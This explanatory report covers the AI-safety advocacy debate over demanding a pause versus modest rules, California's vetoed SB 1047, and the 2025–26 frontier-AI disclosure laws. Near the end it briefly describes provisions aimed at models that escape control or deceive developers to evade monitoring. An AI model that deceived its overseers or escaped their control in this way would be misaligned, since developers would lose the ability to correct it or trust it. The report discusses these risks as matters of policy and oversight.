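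A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum also pointed out that Anthropic had just accepted a promise of $4 billion from Amazon, which gave it a large incentive to decide that its models were still below the next danger level.

### Did the accused want a stop?

Leahy and Alfour called Christiano "the loudest silence". Christiano answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce catastrophic risk. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

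Greenblatt objected that the people under attack mostly did not hold the belief that Leahy and Alfour ascribed to them. They might think that the risk was above 10% if nobody did anything, and still think that measures other than a pause could bring it below 10%. He gave his own rough estimates of the chance of doom, and warned that he had not considered them carefully:

| Policy | Chance of doom | Reduction |
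| --- | --- | --- |
| No particular policy assumed | 35% | |
| US executive order pausing the scaling of models in 2024 | 25% | 10 points |
| Good regulator that legally requires something like RSPs | 5% | 30 points |
| Strong international pause of ten years or more, including on hardware | 3% | 32 points |

On these figures, the regulator would provide 30 of the 32 points that the international pause would. If an advocate could campaign for only one, the pause would be the better choice only if it were at least 94% as likely to happen as the regulator, and almost nobody would think it was. Someone with Greenblatt's estimates could therefore be terrified of AI, say so, and sincerely prefer legally required RSPs to a campaign for a pause.

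The estimates exaggerate what the policies would achieve because, as Greenblatt noted, they include what each policy's adoption would reveal about the world. A government that passed a strict law would probably be taking AI seriously in other ways too, and some of the 30 points would come from these.

Greenblatt also thought that Leahy and Alfour had confused different kinds of pause. If a pause only stopped companies from training larger models, chips and algorithms would keep improving, and a company could use them to catch up quickly when the pause ended. He thought a sufficient pause would be more like asking chipmakers such as Nvidia to mostly shut down. Working out which pause would be better than a good set of RSPs is a technical problem, and he gave this as a reason more people didn't simply say they wanted a pause.

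Collman doubted that RSPs would ever trigger a pause. He thought everyone might die before it was clear that stopping was necessary. He also thought that without objective tests that every company had accepted, a worried company could always argue that pausing alone would achieve nothing. He did not expect anyone to find tests good enough to show that continued scaling was safe. If he was right, Greenblatt's 5% was far too low.

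This was a disagreement about how well a policy would work, and both sides could hold their views honestly. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or in the companies' safety teams believed the statement that Leahy and Alfour wanted from them. If they didn't, the demand would make real disagreement look like dishonesty. Leahy and Alfour had some evidence, since people had told them privately that they wanted a stop. But they did not identify those people, and Greenblatt predicted that the people they did name would have reasonable answers.

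### Is omission lying?

Even an advocate who holds the belief may not be lying by keeping quiet about it. One commenter on the post takes iron supplements once a week. Nearly everyone who meets the commenter assumes otherwise, so by Leahy and Alfour's definition the commenter is lying to almost all of them. The commenter suggested amending the definition with the ideas of Paul Grice, a philosopher who studied what listeners can reasonably expect a speaker to mention. An official would expect someone advising a government on AI to mention extinction, so silence about it seems different from silence about iron supplements, which misleads nobody in a way that matters.

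In a follow-up, Alfour defended a broad definition of lying that covered anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs, including omissions, misdirection and honest accidents. He used "liar" to mean someone with a predictable pattern of such lies, possibly only on one subject or in one job. He accepted some lies, such as those about one's private life, but wanted extremely high standards on the subject of human extinction.

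If people can lie by accident, the accusation is easier to prove but less serious, because showing that an advocate lied does not show that the advocate meant to deceive anyone. Yet Leahy and Alfour had also accused people of lying "for personal gain", which is a claim about motives. A commenter on the original post objected that someone who seeks influence to make the future go well for everyone is not after personal gain in the usual sense.

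Eli Tyre, who had talked to AI policy staff while helping to evaluate grants, described a more typical case. Advocates often argue for regulating frontier models because AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Tyre thought most of them sincerely believed in that danger but worried more about AI taking over, which they left out because it sounded less credible. He did not consider this lying unless an advocate who was asked directly about a takeover implied a lower risk than they believed in. He still found the omissions worrying, since the people best placed to give governments a serious warning might not give it until it was too late.

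In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (Habryka and OliviaJ, 2023), Habryka discussed the same problem with OliviaJ, a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington. Both sympathised with advocates who found extinction hard to explain in a short meeting. OliviaJ was often tempted to mention it only briefly before moving on to terrorists and foreign adversaries, because fewer steps connected those dangers to the policies under discussion. But OliviaJ also thought that much of what advocates told officials had a "missing mood". A speaker who calls for a balance between innovation and safety may say nothing false, but doesn't sound like someone who thinks everybody might die. Officials who hear this may start mentioning catastrophic risk in press releases without believing in it enough to take drastic action.

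Habryka was less forgiving of advocates who asked their friends to hide connections with one another. He feared that officials who discovered such a network would stop trusting all of its members, including the open ones. He was also unimpressed by the accusers. He said that months earlier, Alfour had pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI because they would damage relations with the company. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account of this from Conjecture, but agreed that Conjecture itself had often left things out.

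### Jason Matheny's answer

Habryka tested Tyre's line about direct questions against a Senate hearing. The witness was Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government. Near the end, Senator Gary Peters mentioned some experts' catastrophic projections and asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. In Habryka's slightly paraphrased transcript, Matheny answered "I don't know" and called it a really difficult question. He then said some measures made sense whether AGI was near or far, including standards with outside tests and audits, and tracking where large amounts of computing power go.

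Habryka didn't think this answer reflected what Matheny believed. He considered Matheny about the most powerful person in AI policy and knew of Matheny's reputation for being unusually open. He argued that if even Matheny answered like this, nobody could rely on AI policy experts to be frank when asked. Habryka was unsure whether to call the answer a lie, and partly wanted to show that Tyre's definition was too broad. Another commenter was somewhat disappointed by the answer but thought that calling "I don't know" a lie was "a bit of a stretch".

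Nobody in the exchange produced a statement by Matheny, public or private, that contradicted his answer. A person who thinks the risk could be anywhere between 1% and 50% doesn't know what it is, and can honestly say so. Such a person could also have told the senator that the risk included human extinction. Matheny didn't, which made his answer less informative but doesn't show that he was hiding a belief. When Habryka raised the example again with OliviaJ, he said Matheny "just responded" that he didn't know, which leaves out the policies Matheny went on to recommend.

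Company leaders had also been vague in the Senate. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum considered Altman's failure to mention extinction a lie of omission. Amodei had implied in a podcast that the chance of doom was between 10% and 25%, but according to the same commenter he left this out of his Senate testimony, so senators listening to him would have learned less than the podcast's audience. A defender of the companies could reply that Amodei had given his figure in public, where any senator could find it, and that the heads of the leading companies had signed the extinction statement.

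### Stating the risk without endorsing a pause

The commenter who had defended Matheny distinguished two demands that Leahy and Alfour had treated as one. Experts should say clearly that AI could be catastrophic, the commenter argued, but need not say that governments should pause it. The commenter drew a comparison with climate change, where scientists had helped the cause by publicly calling the danger real. In the commenter's view, pressure on scientists to say that environmentalism or "degrowth", a deliberate shrinking of the economy, would solve climate change had substantially hurt the cause, even though magically halving consumption probably would solve the problem.

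The commenter gave no evidence for this history, but the distinction is useful. An expert on how AI systems fail may know little about whether a government could enforce a pause, and an expert who endorses a pause gives its opponents a reason to reject the warning too.

This commenter was open about wanting AI to stop, and would "absolutely" press a magic button that halted all AGI progress for 50 years, but thought that a generic pause imposed by governments would be bad policy. These views are consistent because the button would have no loopholes and need no enforcement. Some of the people Leahy and Alfour heard say in private that they would like AI to stop may have had that kind of halt in mind, rather than a government pause.

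### Spoiling a policy for those who follow

A clumsy advocate can also hurt later proposals for similar policies. Tyre reported that nearly everyone he spoke to in AI policy worried about newcomers "poisoning the well". In his example, some enthusiastic young people meet with congressional staff and propose a licensing system for AI without knowing which coalitions matter in Congress or what could pass. The staff are polite but laugh about it later. Six months later, an established think tank proposes much the same policy, and the staff already associate it with fools. Tyre believed this really happens, because officials have little time and judge an idea partly by who supports it.

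However, the newcomers in this example fail because they know little about Congress. Their request for licensing is no larger than the one Altman had made to the Senate that May, and the think tank also asks for licensing. The example is a reason to send experienced people, but it is weaker evidence on whether those people should ask for less. There was little other evidence on that question, and the available accounts were second-hand. Tyre had heard of one advocate in Washington who lost standing by admitting to serious concern about superintelligence, and OliviaJ had heard of at least one congressional office that took someone less seriously after hearing about existential risk.

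Advocates who fear spoiling things for others feel pressure to sound like everyone else. Tyre suspected that policy advocates were preventing the Overton window from moving by all staying inside it. Fifty respected people who put the risk of extinction above 10% would be harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky alone. At least one policy organisation he talked to had reached a similar view, and wanted a new group not to coordinate its messages with it.

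Habryka thought the events of 2023 supported openness. For about five years, as he remembered it, people in AI governance had been the loudest in urging others not to discuss extinction in public. Then some people stopped listening to them and published the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and the extinction statement, and policy began to move. But he also offered another explanation, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed what officials would listen to and the same warnings would have failed a few years earlier. OliviaJ leaned towards this second explanation. The letters appeared soon after the products, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

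### Publishing the ideal and the current ask

As a compromise, Collman suggested that organisations state both what they would ideally like and what they are currently pushing for. For example, an advocate of RSPs might say that an enforceable international halt would be safest, that no government will agree to one yet, and that companies should accept binding limits in the meantime.

He wanted everyone with influence over policy to know which solution the experts considered ideal, and to know that the only objections to it were about feasibility. In a comment that Mowshowitz (2023) quoted in *AI #35*, a newsletter on AI, he argued that a stop was much less likely if most influential people didn't realise the experts would prefer one.

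Greenblatt thought it was often good to state the ideal, but he didn't want to punish people who didn't. He pointed out that campaigners for partial cuts in nuclear weapons are not lying when they don't mention that world peace would be better. He also said that if he ran the US he would mainly require safety standards like those in RSPs, because strong international coordination was lacking. Daniel Filan, another commenter, replied that someone running the US would be in a great position to seek that coordination, and certainly wouldn't get it without telling anyone that it would be better.

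Some advocates have since adopted the practice. Malo Bourgon, who leads Yudkowsky's institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the world needed to be able to make and enforce agreements to stop advancing the frontier of AI. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that the political will for this did not exist and asked for a smaller step, building the capacity to stop. The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence is another case. By the time Daniel Kokotajlo discussed it on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, he had revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it, which he could do without changing what he recommended.

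Advocates who publish both their ideal policy and the one that seems feasible have a good answer to the charge of insincerity, since anyone can compare the ideal policy with their warning about extinction. They have a weaker answer to the worry about sounding extreme, because opponents can quote the ideal policy and ignore the rest.

### When a long shot is worth as much as a likely law

Some invented numbers show what the two sides were disagreeing about. Suppose that a disclosure law has a 50% chance of passing and would cut the chance of extinction by 0.2 percentage points. A treaty against superintelligence has a 1% chance and would cut it by 10 points. Multiplying each chance by the benefit gives the expected reduction in risk:

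- Law: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points
- Treaty: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points

An advocate who can campaign for only one of them has no reason, on these figures, to prefer either. Small changes break the tie:

| If, instead, | Law | Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the treaty has a 2% chance | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| the treaty has a 0.5% chance | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| the law cuts risk by only 0.05 points | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| the law, once passed, creates a 2% chance of a later treaty | 0.2 | 0.1 |
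| the law, once passed, halves the 1% chance of a treaty that others are seeking | 0.075 | 0.1 |

The treaty's chance matters most and is the hardest number to estimate. The law is twice as good as the treaty if that chance is 0.5% but only half as good if it is 2%, and nobody can easily tell those two apart. The last two rows cover the dispute over whether a modest law leads to stronger ones or uses up the political will for them. Two people who agree completely about the danger can therefore make very different requests.

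The same arithmetic applies to Collman's proposal. Suppose an advocate campaigns for the law but says a treaty would be better, and the remark puts off enough legislators to lower the law's chance of passing from 50% to 45%. This reduces the law's expected benefit by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 points. The remark is worth making if it raises the treaty's chance by more than a tenth of a percentage point, since 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If the advocate thinks the remark would leave the law no chance of passing, it would have to raise the treaty's chance by more than a full percentage point.

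To illustrate Leahy and Alfour's complaint about coordination, suppose that ten organisations support the law and each adds 5 points to its 50% chance. If one of them switches to the treaty, the law's chance falls to 45%, and suppose that a treaty with a single supporter has a 0.05% chance. The expected reduction falls from 0.1 to 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.095 points, slightly worse than before. Each organisation therefore has a good reason to stay moderate for as long as the others do. But if all ten switch together and the treaty's chance rises to 5%, the expected reduction is 0.5 points, five times what the law offered. The joint announcement that Leahy and Alfour imagined would solve this problem, provided that ten organisations really could raise the treaty's chance to 5%. If they could raise it only to 0.5%, the expected reduction would be 0.05 points, half of what the law offered.

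## California's SB 1047: a limited bill read in opposite ways

In 2024, California nearly enacted a safety law for the most expensive AI models. Some of the people behind Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) feared extinction, but the bill would have let companies keep building more powerful AI. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, its supporters disagreed about what had gone wrong. One of the drafters thought they had asked for slightly too much, while Nate Soares, who wrote a book with Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence, thought they had asked for so little that it looked suspicious.

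### What the bill required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* in February 2024. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from an AI committing crimes on its own.

Before training a large model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out the model being able, or nearly able, to enable such harm. It could rule this out if, for example, the model would score lower on every relevant test than a model already judged safe. The developer then certified its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office. A developer that couldn't rule out the danger had to write a safety protocol, guard the model against theft and be able to shut it down.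 If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not start training.

Legislators changed much of this before they passed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August:

| | As introduced | As passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or likely to perform about as well | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, plus some costly modified versions |
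| Before training | Rule out dangerous capabilities or adopt a safety protocol; don't train if an unreasonable risk remains | Adopt and publish a safety protocol; take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks |
| Before release | Test the model; don't release it if an unreasonable risk remains | Much the same |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down a model not yet judged safe | Be able to stop training and shut down every copy the developer controls |
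| Audits | Outside auditors "as appropriate" | An outside audit every year from 2026 |
| Reports | Yearly certification; safety incidents within 72 hours | Yearly signed statement; safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Fines | Up to 10% of development costs, excluding labour, then up to 30% for later violations | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, then up to 30%, but only for violations that caused harm or theft or an imminent threat to public safety |

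For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the largest fine would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The state's attorney general could also have sued for damages. The final bill would have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and set up a board to approve new regulations.

Some changes strengthened the bill. The requirement for a yearly outside audit was stricter than the original wording, and the attorney general could now seek an injunction without first showing harm or an imminent threat. But the bill no longer banned developers from starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer that took the required precautions could train a model of any size. It still couldn't release one that posed an unreasonable risk, but it judged the risk itself and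 didn't need an official's approval. The final bill therefore went further than mandatory testing but didn't give a regulator the power to block releases.

Neither version mentions extinction, but both warn that AI could help people create weapons of mass destruction. The final bill comes closest to the fear of AI taking over in its list of critical harms, which includes mass casualties caused by a model acting with limited human oversight.

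### Opposition to a light bill

Scott Alexander's *SB 1047: our side of the story* gives the supporters' version of the political fight, relying mostly on anonymous sources. By this account, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after legislators adopted its suggestions.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Meta executive told lawmakers that the bill would make AI "less safe" and endanger the open-source models that small businesses rely on. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote that its "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source community. Her claim was wrong about the final text, whose shutdown rule covered only copies under the developer's control, not copies that other people had downloaded. Open-source developers still had reason to worry, because they would have had to judge before release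 whether other people's modified versions would be dangerous, and they could not recall a model afterwards.

Critics also warned that developers would face perjury charges. *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie, and that doctors sign routine forms under the same penalty. Legislators had removed the perjury provision by August. After the veto, CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, still said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation "at tremendous risk".

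Supporters described a much milder bill. According to ASIS's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that would write into law promises the large AI companies had already made. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that most of its safeguards amounted to companies having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. A company could have complied and kept training larger models, which the 2023 pause letter had asked companies to stop doing. The public does not seem to have found the bill extreme either. Alexander reports that Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on.

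Asking for less than a pause therefore did not protect the bill's supporters from the worry about sounding extreme, or from suspicion. Many opponents called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. According to Alexander, they never dropped the claim, even after three of those companies came out against the bill.

### The veto

Both houses passed the bill by roughly three to one. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone had deployed it somewhere risky or given it sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence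 about how AI systems were developing, and he worried about holding back innovation.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he said that developers must adopt safety protocols. In his office's reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

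The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted to regulate uses instead of models, because such a law would be stricter for a small model in a risky setting and looser for a large one doing harmless work. Alexander thought this would miss the dangers the bill was written for, because a terrorist group that modified a general-purpose model would not obey California's rules on how to use it. He suspected that Newsom was repaying wealthy donors who opposed the bill, but did not show that this was why Newsom vetoed it.

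Nothing in Newsom's message questions the supporters' sincerity. It doesn't mention extinction.

### Why Soares thought the bill looked fishy

Soares gave his explanation in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (June 2025), published by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was friends with some of the bill's drafters and had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and about the need for "regulations with teeth". He thought the bill had very little force to begin with, and that legislators soon removed what it had.

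Soares then looked at what national politicians were saying. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the US behind China in AI, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares concluded that politicians saw the bill as regulatory capture of a normal young industry and had not understood that it was about extinction. He thought this was a natural reading, because people who really believed everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and a bill that asked for them would "practically be fishy".

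Soares believes his friends are afraid of AI, but he predicts that the size of the request will make other people doubt it.

His summary that SB 1047 "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports" makes the request look smaller than it was, because it leaves out the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the fines. His description of the first draft is also ungenerous, since that draft forbade some training runs and would have let a court order a developer to delete a model. But a weaker version of his point holds. A fine would not deter much if the violation killed everyone, and a ban on release would not contain a model that escaped during training. The final bill did require reasonable care during training, but it left the developer to decide what that meant.

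The quotations from Cruz and Vance are weak evidence, partly because neither man had a vote on the bill. Only Vance complained about regulatory capture. Cruz's complaint was about China, and a person can make it without doubting anyone's sincerity. At least one politician understood the bill's purpose well and opposed it partly for that reason. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus quotes a letter in which Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren objected that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Marcus supported the bill but also thought it too narrow.

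Soares's account also doesn't distinguish between two ways a small bill might fail. Some politicians might never hear the extinction warning, because the bill doesn't contain it, and so take the bill for ordinary regulation. Others might hear the warning, compare it with the bill and decide that the drafters can't mean it. Only the second group would find anything fishy. Cruz and Vance could belong to either group. The first needs to hear the warning, which a drafter can add without asking for anything more, but the second needs to see a larger request.

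The bill's supporters also did not all believe the same thing. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. According to Alexander, that group had no part in the extinction debate and wanted a public computing cluster, which the bill included. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, pointed out that some of the actors who endorsed it dismissed catastrophic risk. Because the whole coalition could agree on the bill, it is a poor guide to what the most frightened members would have asked for on their own.

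### The drafter's reading

A friend of Soares who had helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson from its veto. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker. On this view, Soares's advice would have made things worse.

This view has some merit. The bill needed only Newsom's signature, and he said he supported safety protocols. Some critics would have accepted a narrower bill. Ball had already advocated reporting requirements for frontier models (*A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*), and after the veto he suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. California enacted a narrower disclosure law later in 2025, which fits the friend's reading better than Soares's. However, legislators had already weakened SB 1047, and three of the largest AI companies still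 opposed it. Newsom's complaint about small models would also have applied to a weaker bill that covered only large ones.

Soares conceded that the veto "didn't actually discriminate" between the two views, because both predicted that this bill would run into trouble. California had tried only one bill, so nobody could observe what would have happened to a blunter or milder one.

The two friends may not have disagreed about the vote. In the discussion under the post, Soares recalled telling the drafters that a bill focused on extinction would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. If he remembered correctly, his friend was trying to get a law passed while Soares wanted to change what politicians thought the problem was, and both could have been right about how to get what they wanted. Soares thought SB 1047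 had not helped the conversation, because it implied that annual safety reports could largely deal with the danger. Another commenter, who thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, asked which of its opponents would have supported a stronger bill. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have.

### Endorsements and a dinner

Soares thought that newer evidence favoured bluntness. He and Yudkowsky had written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which says what its title suggests and calls for an international halt. Before publication they asked people to endorse it, and the MIRI post is fairly candid about who answered:

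| People approached | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Celebrities, by cold email | Few replied |
| Media personalities | A whole tier said they don't endorse books, though many offered interviews |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, and some gave private praise |
| National security professionals, about seven | Five gave strong praise, one a qualified statement, and one had no time |
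| People reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke | Most gave a solid endorsement |

Five out of seven is an impressive result for a book with that title, and Soares had not expected it. But seven people are very few, and he doesn't explain how he and Yudkowsky chose them. He gives no numbers for most of the other groups, because he and Yudkowsky tried to keep a table of whom they had asked and it "quickly devolved into chaos". A commenter from the book's side argued that the endorsements would be surprising even if completely cherry-picked, since authors usually can't find any like them. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks no serious person would endorse such a book, but it helps less in estimating how a typical official would react.

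Praising a book is also easier than voting for a bill. An endorser can think the danger deserves discussion without supporting the remedy the book proposes. Elected officials, who have to defend their votes, were among the groups that mostly stayed silent. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them would endorse it in public. Soares took the private praise as a sign that the world was ready to talk, though the drafter could argue from the public silence that it wasn't ready to legislate.

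Soares's best story from private meetings is about a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, fearing that AI would start improving itself and that superintelligence would wipe everyone out. The official thought this could begin within three years.

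The guests had misjudged their audience, and being cautious gained them nothing. But the official was already afraid before anyone at the table spoke bluntly, so the story doesn't show that bluntness persuades people who aren't already afraid. Some of Soares's acquaintances suspected that officials who talk like this are telling supporters what they want to hear. Soares could not share details of most such conversations, so it is hard for others to judge how typical this one was.

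Other public remarks were as hard to interpret as the veto. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI were getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign, but Soares thought it was a good one because Vance was engaging with the real problem.

The drafter said the incoming endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window, but was still not sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder. Bluntness that succeeded in 2025 might not have worked in 2023, when the drafters were making their choices. A commenter who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023 supported this caveat, recalling fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing the words "extinction" and even "AGI", but thought that problem had gone by 2025.

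Another commenter attributed almost all of the change to AI becoming more capable, which was similar to OliviaJ's explanation for the events of 2023. Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive to him in the summer of 2023, which was partly why he proposed the book. He credited the people who had been briefing Congress bluntly since then. If he is right about the staff, the bill's drafters could have been bolder from the start, though the reception he got from congressional staff is weak evidence of how California's governor would have responded.

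### Objections from readers

The commenter who had asked whom a stronger bill would win over also denied that the drafters lacked courage. The drafters this commenter knew were quite happy to say it was "ridiculous" that AI companies faced no constraints that might help mitigate extreme risks. Soares thought even this sentence was timid, because "risks" suggests something unlikely. He argued that a passenger in a car heading for a cliff doesn't propose discussing gravity risks. He added that saying such things when asked is different from writing them into a bill. He is right that the drafters didn't write them in, but a legislator who wanted to know what the Center for AI Safety feared could have read its extinction statement from the year before.

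Other readers objected to Soares's advice that people share their concerns as if they were obvious and sensible. One commenter agreed that advocates should not sound ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't share it, because the listener may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks them stupid, and will find it harder to ask why anyone would believe it. Soares accepted most of this and reworded the passage. A note in a later copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* explains that by courage he meant naming the real problem in plain language, which a speaker can do politely.

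His advice also has different results for people with different beliefs. One reader agreed with him about confidence but did not believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence. This reader thought an advocate could say just as confidently that the threat was real and that society should do more about it. Another, speaking for people who put the risk at about 25%, said they could not honestly call AI development ridiculous and demand that it stop, because a badly managed stop might make things much worse. This reader drew a comparison to Iranian leftists who had confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime but did not control what replaced it. A bill that these two readers drafted with complete frankness might look a lot like SB 1047.

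Soares made the range of opinion sound narrower than it is when he wrote in the discussion that hardly anyone who had studied the issues thought the danger was "really small". Readers cited the AI researcher Quintin Pope, whose estimate one of them remembered as about 1%. Another said they had met educated sceptics whose estimates were at least that low. Soares pointed out that he had allowed for exceptions, but the 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests there are quite a few. A legislator who has met such people has no reason to assume that everyone behind an AI safety bill expects to die, and without that assumption a request for audits and safety protocols isn't suspicious.

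## The disclosure laws of 2025 and the case for asking for information first

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires AI companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it gives no official the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. New York adopted a similar law that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

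Anthropic supported all three. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, has since written that such measures were "not enough" and explained why the company asked for them anyway.

### What California requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue (including that of affiliated companies) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

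- Publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review it every year and publish and justify any important change within 30 days.
- Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results.
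- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
- Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses. No frontier developer may mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

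The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. SB 1047's fines could have been ten times as large or more.

A large developer also risks a fine if it breaks its own framework, so SB 53 makes a company's safety promises binding. But the company decides what to promise, and officials may not find out when it breaks a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

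The sponsors had wanted somewhat more. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added yearly outside audits to the bill, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law does not require them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it only after negotiating changes, which became law the following March. The changes cut the maximum fines to a tenth and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

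The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows SB 53. It also sets up an office to administer the law and makes large developers pay for it. A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement naming its main owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but a developer can meet it without showing that its model is safe.

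Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds the yearly audit that California dropped. The auditor must come from outside the company and have no financial interest in it, and the company must publish the auditor's report with sensitive details removed.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
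| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First official summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | By January 2029 |

Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the dates for New York, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the dates when Illinois's duties begin. As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

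The Illinois bill was not very controversial. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that it passed the House unanimously, only five senators voted against it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. However, TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

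### The danger the sponsors described

California's legislators wrote into the law their concern that advanced AI "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. They wanted the law to "alert policymakers and the public" to serious risks, and they acknowledged that safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, one of the sponsors in Illinois, adapted the proverb about teaching a man to fish, warning that an AI taught to fish "might just empty the whole river trying to figure out how". This is a simple version of a common worry about superintelligence, that it might pursue a harmless goal by ruinous means. Representative Daniel Didech, another sponsor, focused on harms that had already happened, such as an attack on a water utility. He compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which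 governments had made safer without banning them.

None of the three state laws mentions extinction. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

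Still, some of the duties would be strange if the only concern were ordinary product safety. A company must assess the risks of models that it uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also report when a model deceives it to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These clauses are aimed at AI systems that turn against the people who build them, which a critic who looks only at the size of the request would miss.

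### Why Amodei wanted information first

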